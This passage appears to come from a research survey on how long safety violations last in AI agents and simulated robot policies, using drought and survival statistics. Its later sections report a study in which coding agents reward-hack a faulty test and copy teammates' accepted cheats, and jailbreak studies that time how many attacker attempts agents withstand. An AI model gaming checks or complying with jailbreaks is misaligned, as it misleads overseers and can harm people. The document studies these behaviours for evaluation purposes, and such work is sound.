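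Repeated trials of the same task are not independent either, because a difficult task may cause the same failure each time. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks ten times, and results from the same task have a correlation of 0.5. These 1,000 trials contain about as much information as 182 independent ones. The confidence ranges above would then be too narrow, and a set of trials with no failures would be weaker evidence than it appears.

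Estimating a return period also requires assuming that the process stays the same. Guerrero-Salazar and Yevjevich assumed that the climate of the next 150–200 years would be essentially like that of the past 150–200, but a developer may change an agent's model, prompt or tools within weeks. OpenAI added a monitor to its long-running model after early incidents, so episodes from before that change are a poor guide to how long later ones will last, and a return period calculated from both sets of data would not be accurate for either period.

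A change in tasks can have the same effect without any change to the agent. Suppose an agent has a 100-step episode every 2,000 steps on database work and every 200,000 steps on text editing. If database work makes up 10% of its steps, the overall return period is about 18,000 steps. If that share rises to 50%, the return period falls to about 4,000 steps. Reporting a separate return period for each type of task lets users calculate the overall return period for their own mix.

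Unlike hydrologists, developers can run many copies of an agent at once. A thousand copies of agent B, each taking 1,000 steps a day, would produce about 135 episodes a day that last at least 100 steps. A developer could therefore measure fairly rare episodes before replacing the agent. But an episode that is rare for one copy may happen daily across a large deployment. The copies also share weaknesses, so a faulty tool update could push hundreds of them into long episodes on the same afternoon, which an average of 135 a day would not show.

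## How time windows and averages change the result

Evaluators rarely publish a verdict for every step. They usually group steps into blocks called windows, such as minutes, tasks or whole trials, and give each window one number. The choice of window can change which of two agents looks safer, even if everyone agrees on the verdict at each step.

### How a window can reverse a ranking

A common rule marks a window as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The any-violation rule does this with the whole trial as the window. In a two-state chain, a window of W steps is entirely safe only if its first step is safe and the agent avoids entering the unsafe state at each of the other W − 1 steps. If a is the chance of entering that state from a safe step, then:

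chance that a window contains an unsafe step = 1 − (1 − exposure)(1 − a)^(W−1)

The table applies this formula to agents A and B, which are both unsafe in 5% of steps. A has one-step lapses, while B stays unsafe for an average of 50 steps at a time. The table also adds agent D, which has one-step lapses in 1% of its steps.

| Window | Agent A | Agent B | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5% | 5% | 1% |
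| 10 steps | 42% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 steps | 99.5% | 14% | 64% |
| 1,000 steps | nearly 100% | 67% | nearly 100% |

Agent B spends five times as long in unsafe states as agent D. D scores better with windows of up to five steps, but B scores better with longer windows because its unsafe steps are concentrated in few of them. The figures for agent A assume that its lapses occur at random. If they occurred exactly every 20 steps, every window of 20 or more steps would contain one.

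Psychologists who observe children's behaviour use the same kind of score, called partial interval recording. Pustejovsky and Swan (2014), in *Four methods for analyzing partial interval recording data*, give an example in which a teaching technique lengthens both a child's outbursts and the gaps between them, and the share of time spent in disruption rises from 33% to 40%. An observer who checks 15-second windows for any disruption would see the score fall from 0.89 to 0.68 and wrongly conclude that the technique works, even though the window length is the same before and after. A change that makes an agent's violations rarer but much longer could mislead a developer in the same way.

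The score also depends on where the windows start. Agent B's block covers steps 600 to 649. If the evaluator divides the trial into steps 1–100, 101–200 and so on, the block touches two windows, because step 600 falls in the 501–600 window and the rest fall in the next. Shifting every window one step earlier puts the whole block in a single window and halves the score.

*Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection* (Cheng and Adepeju, 2014) found similar effects in crime records from the London borough of Camden. A statistical search for burglary hotspots found one at each of three time scales (daily, weekly and monthly), but in a different place each time. With weekly data, one hotspot appeared only when the week started on a Tuesday or a Saturday. Four shoplifting hotspots appeared at all three scales, and Cheng and Adepeju suggest giving more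 weight to clusters that still appear after such changes. An evaluator can also slide the window along one step at a time and average the results, which removes the effect of the starting point but not of the window's length.

### Short trials and long deployments

Although exposure needs no separate time window, it still depends on the length of the trial, because trials usually begin with the agent in a safe state. An agent that rarely enters the unsafe state but stays there for a long time will look very safe in short trials. The table gives the average exposure of agents B and D when every trial starts in a safe state.

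| Trial length | Agent B | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 steps | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 steps | 4.8% | 1% |

Agent B would appear about twice as safe as agent D in a benchmark with 10-step trials, but a company that ran both for 1,000 steps would find B almost five times worse. Both agents behave the same way in the two settings, but in a 10-step trial B rarely has time to enter the unsafe state, and when it does, the trial ends before most of the episode has happened.

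Real agents may also get worse as a trial goes on, which would widen the gap. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects that the chance of completing a task falls from 0.42 at 8 steps, a typical length for one popular benchmark, to 0.24 at 100 steps. The paper advises developers to plan for a lower chance than projected, because the risk of failure per step rose during its trials. These figures measure task success, so they do not show that violations become more frequent or longer, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from short trials.

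Evaluators could measure the effect of trial length by testing the same agent at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks report success rates and that fewer vary length in a controlled way. Qi and colleagues recommend tests that deliberately lengthen trials.

The evaluator must set the length of the time window, not leave it to depend on the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Under the any-violation rule, an agent that fails repeatedly gets a longer window and so more chances to be marked unsafe. Comparing agents over the same number of steps avoids this.

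### Averaging periods in drought indices

Hydrologists have studied how averaging over longer periods changes the events they find. *The Relationship of Drought Frequency and Duration to Time Scales* (McKee, Doesken and Kleist, 1993) introduced an index that compares rainfall over the past 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 months with the normal amount for that place and time of year. It defines a drought as a period in which the index stays below zero and at some point reaches −1 (one standard deviation below normal) or lower.

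A 3-month averaging period gives more than 70 droughts per century, while a 24-month period gives 10 to 15. The total time in drought stays at about 40%, so the average length must rise from under 7 months to between 32 and 48. The averaging period also affects which drought looks worst. At Fort Collins, Colorado, the 1950s drought was the most serious on the 12-month index, but the index split the 1930s into four smaller droughts that, combined, would have been worse than any other.

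McKee and colleagues found much the same pattern in 20 series of random monthly rainfall. Averaging therefore produces long spells even when the underlying data have no persistence, because neighbouring averages share most of their values. If an agent's steps are independent, two successive 10-step averages still share nine steps and have a correlation of 0.9. An evaluator should therefore test for persistence on the original steps, not on a smoothed series.

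Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, show how much this overlap can inflate a forecast's score. For a 12-month drought index in Bangladesh, repeating the latest value as the next month's forecast scored 0.850 on an accuracy scale with a maximum of 1, while their machine-learning forecast scored 0.872. Averages over a whole test period can also hide missed events. Of all their forecasts, the one that improved most on repeating the latest value detected none of the 119 drought months in its test. A monitor that predicts an agent's average risk well could likewise miss every serious violation.

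Long periods can also hide short events, as Hisdal and Tallaksen noted of annual rainfall data. The robot gripper with a 10-newton limit shows what happens to a brief, intense failure:

- **A 40-newton blow.** The gripper normally presses with 4 newtons and hits an object with 40 for one step. The 10-step average peaks at 7.6 newtons, so the blow disappears.
- **A 100-newton blow.** Ten successive averages reach 13.6 newtons. The one-step blow now looks like a mild violation that lasts ten steps.
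- **A steady 12-newton grip.** If it lasts for ten steps or more, the average reaches 12 newtons, and the evaluator detects it.

Averaging suits harms that accumulate slowly, such as overspending against a monthly budget. For harms that a single step can cause, the evaluator can keep the highest value in each window instead. This preserves the peak, but the evaluator should still measure duration from the original steps, since one high value would raise the maximum in ten overlapping windows.

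### Choosing a summary of durations

An evaluator must still decide how to summarise a list of episode lengths. Suppose an agent has 20 unsafe episodes: eleven last 1 step, four last 2, two last 3, two last 12 and one lasts 151. The table shows five summaries of this list and how each changes after two separate improvements. In the first, the longest episode ends 100 steps sooner. In the second, the developer prevents ten of the one-step episodes. The 90th percentile is the shortest length that at least 90% of episodes do not exceed.

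| Summary | Original | Longest episode shortened | Ten short episodes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe time | 200 steps | 100 steps | 190 steps |
| Mean duration | 10 steps | 5 steps | 19 steps |
| Median duration | 1 step | 1 step | 2.5 steps |
| 90th percentile | 12 steps | 12 steps | 12 steps |
| Longest episode | 151 steps | 51 steps | 151 steps |

Preventing ten violations nearly doubles the mean duration, even though the agent is clearly safer, so the mean should always be reported with the number of episodes. The median and the 90th percentile don't change when total unsafe time is halved, because the reduction comes from a single episode longer than both. Total unsafe time falls in both cases but, like exposure, doesn't show how that time is divided among episodes.

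The mean is also unreliable in small samples. If one episode in 20 lasts 151 steps, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of these long episodes, and its mean would then be about 2.6 steps instead of 10. Engineers who run online services have the same problem with "mean time to recovery", the average length of an outage. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Davidovič used simulations to argue that this average is poorly suited to tracking trends or making decisions. *MTTR* (2024), a blog post on the same measure, suggests asking whether most of the past year's disruption came from many short outages or a few long ones. If it came from a few long ones, the observed average may be far from the true average.

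For agents, a reasonable minimum is to report the total unsafe time, the number of unsafe episodes and the length of the longest one. A plot of all the episode durations is better.

### Longest episodes and episodes in progress

The longest episode grows slowly as the trial gets longer. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) explains why with coin tosses. In 250 tosses, there are about 63 runs of heads. About half of them reach two heads, a quarter reach three, and so on, until only about one run reaches seven. Doubling the number of tosses doubles the number of runs at every length, which adds only one head to the expected longest run.

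A trial ten times as long adds only about 114 steps to agent B's longest episode. For an agent whose steps each have an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, it adds less than one step. If the chance of leaving the unsafe state falls as an episode goes on, the longest episode grows faster with trial length than these calculations suggest. Sen (1980), in *Statistical Analysis of Hydrologic Critical Droughts*, likewise found that the duration of the longest drought depends on sample size, the threshold and the correlation between successive values.

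Schilling also points out that the length of the longest run is no more variable in a long sequence than in a short one, but for agent B that variation is large. Its longest episode would last between about 50 and 300 steps in 95% of 10,000-step trials, and between about 165 and 410 steps in 95% of 100,000-step trials. The longest episodes of two copies of the same agent could easily differ by a factor of two or three, so a single longest episode is weak evidence that one agent is worse than another.

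A different problem arises when a supervisor checks an agent at a random moment. In the list of 20 episodes, the mean duration is 10 steps. But 151 of the 200 unsafe steps belong to one episode, so a supervisor who finds the agent in an unsafe state has a 76% chance of having found that episode. The expected length of the episode in progress is:

(sum of squared durations) / (sum of durations) = 23,134 / 200 ≈ 116 steps

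*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) explains the effect with a passenger at a bus stop, who is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. If the standard deviation of the gaps is larger than their mean, the passenger's average wait is longer than the average gap. For the 20 episodes, the supervisor should expect about 58 more unsafe steps, counting the current one, even though the average episode lasts 10 steps. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) gives the general result that the chance of landing in an interval is proportional to its length.

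Both averages are correct. The mean over episodes estimates how long a new violation will last, while the larger figure estimates the length of a violation that a random check finds. An evaluator who averages the durations of violations found in spot checks will get a figure close to 116 and could mistake it for the typical length of a violation.

### Many agents at once

Companies often run many agents together, so an evaluator may also have to combine results across agents. Combining them has the same effect as widening a window. If ten agents are each unsafe in 5% of steps and fail independently, at least one of them is unsafe in about 40% of steps.

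Yevjevich proposed "area-runs" to describe droughts that cover many weather stations. An area-run is the total shortage of water over a region and a period. The analyst must decide whether to measure every station over the same period or over its own dry spell, and whether to fix the region in advance or let it vary with the extent of the drought. For agents, the region becomes a group, such as all the agents that can edit a customer database. Applying area-runs to agents extends Yevjevich's idea and is not an established measure of agent safety.

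A total alone hides important differences. Each of the three cases below adds up to ten agent-hours of unsafe behaviour.

| Measure | Ten agents, one hour together | Ten agents, one hour each in turn | One agent for ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe time | 10 agent-hours | 10 agent-hours | 10 agent-hours |
| Most agents unsafe at once | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Time with at least one agent unsafe | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |
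| Longest spell of any one agent | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 hours |

Ten simultaneous failures could leave nobody to raise the alarm if the agents check one another's work, and could overwhelm a human supervisor who can deal with only one agent at a time. The single ten-hour failure is worse if an intruder needs several hours of access through the same agent. When agents fail in turn, no single agent's record looks alarming, but the group is unsafe for ten hours without a break.

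How likely agents are to fail at the same time depends on how closely their failures are related. Yevjevich noted that annual rainfall at one station is related to rainfall at others up to about 800–1,200 miles away, and treated this dependence as necessary for estimating how often large droughts occur. Guerrero-Salazar and Yevjevich later worked out how runs behave in pairs of related series. Agents' failures may be related because the agents share a model, a set of tools or a record of each other's work.

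Even a weak correlation between agents' failures matters in a large group. Among 1,000 copies of agent B, an average of 50 are unsafe at any moment. If they fail independently, the standard deviation of that number is 7, so there are almost never more than 100 unsafe at once. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents leaves the average at 50 but raises the standard deviation to 69, and moments with more than 100 unsafe agents could become common.

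### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence that agents' failures can be related in this way. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

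When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating was less common, but still occurred, when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the shared record. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 (34%) cheated too.

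Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying is a more likely explanation than some other cause that neighbours shared, because cheating also rose sharply in the team experiments, where Vaid changed only what the shared record contained.

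The strength of the effect varied widely. On the second problem given to the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An evaluator should therefore estimate how agents' failures are related for each system and type of task. But it is clearly unsafe to assume that agents fail independently when they read each other's work.

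The study counts cheating submissions and does not measure how long any agent kept cheating. The 30% in the last network round could be agents that had cheated in every round, or new ones that had just started while others stopped. The closest evidence on persistence comes from agents that moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The influence therefore seems to carry over mainly through the conversation, but two problems are too few to show how long it lasts. Vaid plans to release results for each agent, which may let other researchers trace individual agents from round to round.

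### What to publish so that others can recalculate

No single window or average suits every purpose, so evaluators should publish enough for readers to apply their own. At a minimum, this means:

- **The record of each step.** A safe or unsafe verdict is enough for durations and spacing, but severity requires the measured value and its threshold.
- **The clock.** Readers need to know what counts as a step, and a timestamp for each one allows them to find failures that happened together.
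- **The window.** This includes its length, where it starts and whether the published figure is an average, a maximum or an any-violation score.
- **The length of every trial.** Without it, readers can't interpret the longest episode or tell which episodes were cut short.

If an evaluator publishes only window scores, readers can sometimes estimate the mean duration from scores at two window lengths. Agent B scores 5% with one-step windows and 14% with 100-step windows. From these figures, the formula for windows gives a mean duration of about 52 steps, close to the true value of 50. But the calculation assumes a two-state chain, and Pustejovsky and Swan warn that all methods for recovering durations from summary scores rest on strong assumptions.

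Publishing the full record of yes/no verdicts is usually easy. For 1,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, the record fits into 125 kilobytes, and it can leave out any confidential text in the agents' logs.

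## How long safety violations last in robot policies

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how long robots stay in unsafe states. Both test vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each benchmark uses simulated tasks from both LIBERO, in which an arm handles objects on a tabletop, and RoboCasa365, which is set in kitchens. A step lasts 50 milliseconds in both collections.

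### Dividing by the occasions to fail

Huang and colleagues used resetting monitors, which can time repeated violations. They tested five policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks, and those five plus two more on 40 LIBERO tasks. Each policy ran 50 trials per task, for a total of 26,500 trials.

Per-trial scores can reward a robot for doing very little. When the researchers added a long list of safety instructions to one policy's prompt, the share of trials with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. For their main scores, they therefore use the number of times a safety rule came into play as the denominator. For example, the rule about holding objects steadily comes into play each time the robot grasps something.

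risk per occasion = violations / occasions

unsafe time per occasion = unsafe share of the trial / occasions

Suppose one robot grasps ten objects in a trial and drops one, while another grasps two and drops one. Each has one violation, but the risk per grasp is 0.1 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. If each dropped object rolls around for 4% of the trial, the unsafe time per grasp is 0.4% of the trial for the first robot and 2% for the second.

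Scoring per occasion also leaves out rules that never apply. LIBERO has no raw food or taps, for instance, so six of the benchmark's 20 rules never apply there. Scoring per trial would give every policy a perfect result on those six.

Dividing violations by the number of risky situations did not change how the policies ranked, but it helped to explain why violations became rarer. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5, a robot model from Nvidia, that differed only in their training. The best version completed 54.7% of tasks and the worst 17.8%, and the best committed 26% fewer violations. It also got into 26% fewer risky situations, so the risk per situation stayed at about 0.05. The more capable robot broke fewer rules because it got into fewer risky situations, and it handled each one no more safely.

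This average stayed steady even though the risk changed for some rules. The risk of an unstable grasp fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per occasion, while the risk that something missed its container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Neither change affected the average much, because collisions and unsafe starts to an action made up 88% of the occasions.

An occasion is harder to define for collisions, since a robot can hit something at any moment. In the benchmark's list of rules, sustained forbidden contact both triggers the collision rule and breaks it. Every occasion would then be a violation, and the risk would be 1. The published risks are far lower, so the software probably counts a wider set of contacts as occasions. Until that is clear, the collision figures are more useful for comparing policies than for comparing collisions with other hazards.

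### Three rankings of the same hazards

On RoboCasa365, the collision rule applies most often, between 8 and 19 times per trial depending on the policy, compared with about twice for the rule about releasing objects safely. But the two are about equally risky each time they apply. Ranking the rules by unsafe time gives a third order, with cross-contamination first. This violation, in which a robot that has touched raw food touches something clean, takes up 0.48% to 1.01% of the trial per occasion, while most others are almost instantaneous.

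The tasks largely cause cross-contamination, so it is weak evidence about the policies. The task designers placed raw food on boards and counters that the robot has to use, so a robot that does the task exactly as demonstrated still becomes contaminated. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a property of the benchmark.

They also write that this violation lasts until the robot is clean. The simulator has no cleaning action, so by that definition the violation could happen only once per trial. But trials with this violation contain about three on average, so the monitor seems to time each contact with a clean object rather than the whole period the robot is contaminated.

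Like exposure, unsafe time per occasion is a frequency multiplied by a mean duration, so:

mean duration of a violation = unsafe time per occasion / risk per occasion

Cross-contamination has a risk of 1.15 to 1.96, above 1 because one occasion can lead to several violations. Each violation therefore lasts about 0.2% to 0.9% of the trial. Cross-contamination comes first in the third ranking mostly because it happens so often.

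OpenVLA, an older open model, had the worst collision scores of the seven policies on LIBERO, with a risk per occasion of 0.128 and an unsafe time per occasion of 1.98%. Huang and colleagues conclude that its unsafe contacts are both more frequent and longer than any other policy's. The unsafe time alone would not prove that they are longer, since frequent violations raise it too. The same calculation helps here. Dividing 1.98% by 0.128 gives an average of about 15% of the trial per collision, which is a long time for unsafe contact.

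### Longer tasks

On RoboCasa365, the risk per occasion rises from about 0.03 on the simplest tasks to about 0.075 on the longest, and the share of trials with a violation rises from 12% to 60%. Unsafe time per occasion falls, which does not necessarily mean that violations are shorter on long tasks. The table shows two invented trials in which every violation lasts 20 steps.

| Quantity | Short task | Long task |
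|---|---|---|
| Trial length | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Occasions | 10 | 40 |
| Risk per occasion | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Expected violations | 0.3 | 3 |
| Expected unsafe steps | 6 | 60 |
| Unsafe share of the trial | 3% | 6% |
| Unsafe time per occasion | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The long task has ten times as many unsafe steps as the short one but half as much unsafe time per occasion, because its trial is longer and contains more occasions. The published results fit this pattern, since the unsafe share of the whole trial does not fall on longer tasks. An evaluator would need the lengths of violations in steps or seconds to tell whether they become shorter.

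Completing a task does not show that the robot did it safely. Depending on the policy, the risk per occasion was 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed trials as in successful ones. In plating and serving tasks, however, successful trials had a higher risk and more unsafe time than the average for all trials, which suggests that robots often finished these tasks through unsafe contact.

### The longest spells

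*SafeVLA-Bench* covers more policies and reports durations in steps. It tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa365, with 22,500 trials in total. Among the 15 policies that completed more than 90% of LIBERO tasks, 18% to 28% of trials were unsafe. On RoboCasa365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful trials broke at least one rule.

Its main limits are 200 newtons for contact force, 5 millimetres for moving an object that is not part of the task, and 15 degrees for tilting an object while carrying it. The table covers only trials in which the robot broke the rule in question. "Unsafe share" is the share of steps in violation.

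| Violation | Collection | Median unsafe share | 90th percentile of unsafe share | Median longest spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess force | LIBERO | 0.8% | 16.7% | 1 step |
| Excess force | RoboCasa365 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 4 steps |
| Displaced object | LIBERO | 31.1% | 79.6% | 42 steps |
| Displaced object | RoboCasa365 | 19.6% | 98.2% | 47 steps |
| Tilted object | LIBERO | 7.1% | 18.8% | 24 steps |
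| Tilted object | RoboCasa365 | 17.0% | 37.2% | 57 steps |
| Arm touching itself | LIBERO | 5.4% | 31.2% | 20 steps |
| Arm touching itself | RoboCasa365 | 2.4% | 28.1% | 8 steps |

*SafeVLA-Bench* concludes that force violations are brief and that displacement and tilt persist. That is true of the typical trial, but some force violations last much longer. In a tenth of the LIBERO trials with excess force, the robot spent at least a sixth of the trial above the limit.

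When a robot displaces an object, the duration of the violation depends mainly on when the robot moved it. The benchmark measures how far each object is from where it started, and the robot has no instruction to put it back, so the violation usually lasts until the trial ends. If a robot nudges a salt shaker at step 20 of a 100-step trial, the violation lasts 81 steps, but the same mistake at step 90 lasts only 11. A slow robot also gets a longer violation than a quick one, because its trial continues for longer after the push.

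On this reading, the median unsafe share of 31% on LIBERO means a typical push came about two-thirds of the way through the trial. The 90th percentile of 98% on RoboCasa365 means some objects had moved almost as soon as the trial began, perhaps because they were still settling when the simulation started. When the push happened and how far the object moved would be more informative than the duration.

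These spells are also censored, since the shaker is still out of place when the trial stops. *SafeStage* (2026), another robot benchmark, tests for hazards before, during and after a task. In the scenarios that test the final state, 82% of successful trials were unsafe even when the prompt included a general safety reminder, often because the robot left an object in an unstable position. The benchmark reports how often this happens, but not how long the object stays that way before it falls or somebody moves it.

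Tilt is a better test of persistence, because the robot can straighten an object at any time while carrying it. The median of 57 steps on RoboCasa365 is almost three seconds, long enough for a cup to lose much of its contents. Even so, a tilt violation can't last longer than the carry, because the rule stops applying when the robot puts the object down.

The table combines all the policies, so it does not show which have the longest violations. It also gives only the longest spell in each trial, not the number of spells or the time between them. A drought-style analysis would need all three, which the step-by-step records behind the table should contain.

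### Two meanings of a collision

OpenVLA had the worst collisions in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench*, however, it exceeded the force limit in an average of 8.9% of trials, the lowest rate of the 18 policies.

The definitions probably explain much of this. Huang and colleagues ignore the first second of any forbidden contact and set no minimum force, so they record a long, gentle push but miss a short blow. *SafeVLA-Bench* records any contact above 200 newtons, even for a single step, but ignores weaker contact however long it lasts. OpenVLA may lean on things for a long time without pressing hard. The two sets of trials also differ in other ways, so someone would need to score the same trials under both definitions to be sure.

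For the same reason, the question of how long robot collisions last has no single answer. Excess force in *SafeVLA-Bench* typically lasts 50 to 200 milliseconds, while every collision in Huang and colleagues' data involves more than a second of contact.

### How a minimum duration changes the rankings

Many force violations last only one step, so *SafeVLA-Bench* rescored its trials, counting a force violation only when the force stayed above 200 newtons for at least two consecutive steps. This removed 64% of force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. Among the LIBERO policies with success rates above 90%, the share of unsafe trials fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. On RoboCasa365, the share of successful trials that were unsafe fell from 38–56% to 26–46%.

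The benchmark also ranked the policies under other limits and compared these rankings with the originals using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of policies in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The last column covers 15 comparisons, from three safety scores on each of five groups of tasks.

| Change in the rules | Agreement with the original safety ranking | Same policy in first place |
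|---|---|---|
| Force limit of 100 newtons | 0.55 | 10 of 15 |
| Force limit of 500 newtons | 0.68 | 6 of 15 |
| Force above 200 newtons for at least two steps | 0.72 | 7 of 15 |
| Displacement limit of 10 millimetres | 0.83 | 12 of 15 |
| Tilt limit of 30 degrees | 0.87 | 14 of 15 |

Requiring one extra step (50 milliseconds) changed the rankings almost as much as raising the force limit to 500 newtons. An agreement of 0.72 means about six in seven pairs of policies kept their order. This is enough to separate good policies from bad ones, but not to identify the best one, because the top-ranked policy changed in more than half of the comparisons.

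*SafeVLA-Bench* describes its rankings as largely stable under moderate changes, with an average agreement of 0.84. That average includes changes that could not have affected the rankings, such as doubling the joint torque limit when no robot came near the original limit. Among comparisons in which at least one score changed, the average agreement was 0.75.

The share of trials that count as safe depends much more on the force limit than the rankings do. On RoboCasa365, it averages 26% with a limit of 100 newtons, 49% with 200 and 77% with 500. A statement that a robot is "safe in half of its trials" therefore means little unless it gives the limit.

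A limit that depends on duration would let an evaluator ignore brief, harmless violations without also ignoring hard blows. The benchmark's 200-newton limit comes from an international standard for robots that work beside people. That standard allows about twice as much force in a brief contact as in a sustained one. An evaluator could likewise allow up to 400 newtons for a single step and 200 for anything longer. This would ignore a slight one-step excess but still count a 500-newton blow.

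### A severity score that ignores time

*SafeVLA-Bench* scores each trial by its deepest violation because force violations usually end within a few steps, which makes their depth more informative than their duration.

The argument is convincing for force, and the score also works reasonably well for displaced objects, because how long an object stays displaced mostly depends on when it was pushed. The argument is weaker for tilt, because a cup tilted to 21 degrees scores 0.4 whether it stays there for one step or 57, although the longer tilt is far more likely to cause a spill. The benchmark's 15-degree limit is meant to indicate possible spills, so adding up the excess tilt over time would better match its purpose.

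Another approach is to estimate the damage itself. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives each object a "health" score and converts contact forces, temperature and exposure to liquid into damage. Such a score can reflect time without a separate rule for duration, because an object can keep losing health for as long as it stays on a hot stove. However, someone must decide how easily each object breaks, and the simulator needs extra software to track the damage.

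### Simulated durations and real robots

Both benchmarks depend on information that a real robot usually lacks, such as the exact position of every object. Simulated forces are also imprecise. The simulator calculates contacts once per step, which smooths brief impacts, and *SafeVLA-Bench* warns that peak force depends partly on the software. A one-step spell could represent a real impact of a few milliseconds or a contact that lasted the full 50 milliseconds.

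Huang and colleagues checked their monitor against recordings of people operating the robots. It flagged 0.73% of rule checks in the human RoboCasa365 recordings, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer agreed with all 81 violations the monitor found across both collections of human recordings. This is good evidence that the violations are real, but the reviewer did not measure how accurately the monitor timed them.

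The only test on a physical robot was in *SafeVLA-Bench*, where a low-cost arm tried to place groceries in a box in 40 trials recorded on camera. One of its authors watched the videos and found violations in four of the 26 successful trials. In all four, the object slipped or fell early but still landed in the box. The labels record only whether each violation happened, so the durations in both benchmarks remain untested on real robots. Measuring them would require calibrated force sensors and a separate system to track nearby objects, because a robot's joint sensors cannot detect that it has pushed a salt shaker out of place.

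## Onset, persistence and recovery in language-model agents

Robot benchmarks can measure how long a violation lasts because a simulator can check forces and positions at every step. Studies of language-model agents have mostly measured one part of an unsafe episode at a time: when it starts (onset), how long the agent continues (persistence), or whether the agent corrects the problem (recovery). Onset has received the most careful statistical treatment.

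### Survival curves and hazard

Survival analysis is the set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. For an agent, the event of interest is the first failure. The hazard at step t is the chance that the agent first fails at that step, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(first failure at step t | no failure before step t)

The survival curve is the share of trials that still have no failure after each step:

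S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose 10 of 100 trials fail at step 1 and 9 of the remaining 90 fail at step 2. The hazard, the share of remaining trials that fail, is 10% at both steps, and 81% of the trials survive both. A trial that stops without a failure is censored, so it counts toward the hazard only up to the step where it stopped.

If the hazard falls over time, a supervisor should watch the early steps most closely. If it rises, a short test will make the agent look safer than it would be over a long task.

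### Timing the first failure

A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its safety training should make it refuse. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attempts it took to jailbreak tool-using agents. They used 176 prompts based on 44 harmful scenarios. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies in turn, with up to ten messages per strategy, and stopped at the first success. An attack succeeded if the agent completed every stage of the attacker's plan. In English, the attacker succeeded on 29% of prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% with GPT-5.1, 60% with Gemini 3 Flash, 68% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 85% with Qwen3-Next.

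These percentages don't measure how quickly each agent was jailbroken, so the researchers also add up the share of prompts jailbroken within the first strategy, within the first two, and so on up to all ten. If two agents are each jailbroken on half of the prompts, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth, their totals are 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 0.5. The total reflects how many strategies the attacker needed rather than how long the agent was working, because one strategy may take a single message and another may take ten.

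In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) ran a simpler test on three small models without tools. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts up to ten times, word for word, and stopped when the model complied.

| Model | Prompts with no jailbreak after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
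| Qwen3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

The hazard fell over successive attempts for Phi-3 Mini and stayed roughly constant for the other two models. Topol suggests that Phi-3 Mini's safeguards weaken during the first six attempts and that resetting the conversation might help. But each attack was a single turn rather than part of a continuing conversation. If nothing carries over between attempts, the risk for any one prompt should stay the same.

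A more likely explanation is that prompts differ in their chance of success. Suppose half of them have a 40% chance at each attempt and the other half have a 2% chance. The overall hazard is 21% at the first attempt. By the sixth, most of the easy prompts have succeeded and dropped out, so the hazard is only 5%, even though the model has not changed.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would report jailbreaks on about 10% of prompts after ten attempts, the same rate Topol found for Llama 3.2. In a separate check, Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases. That figure includes both safe answers marked as jailbreaks and jailbreaks marked as safe, so the low jailbreak rates for Llama and Qwen are uncertain.

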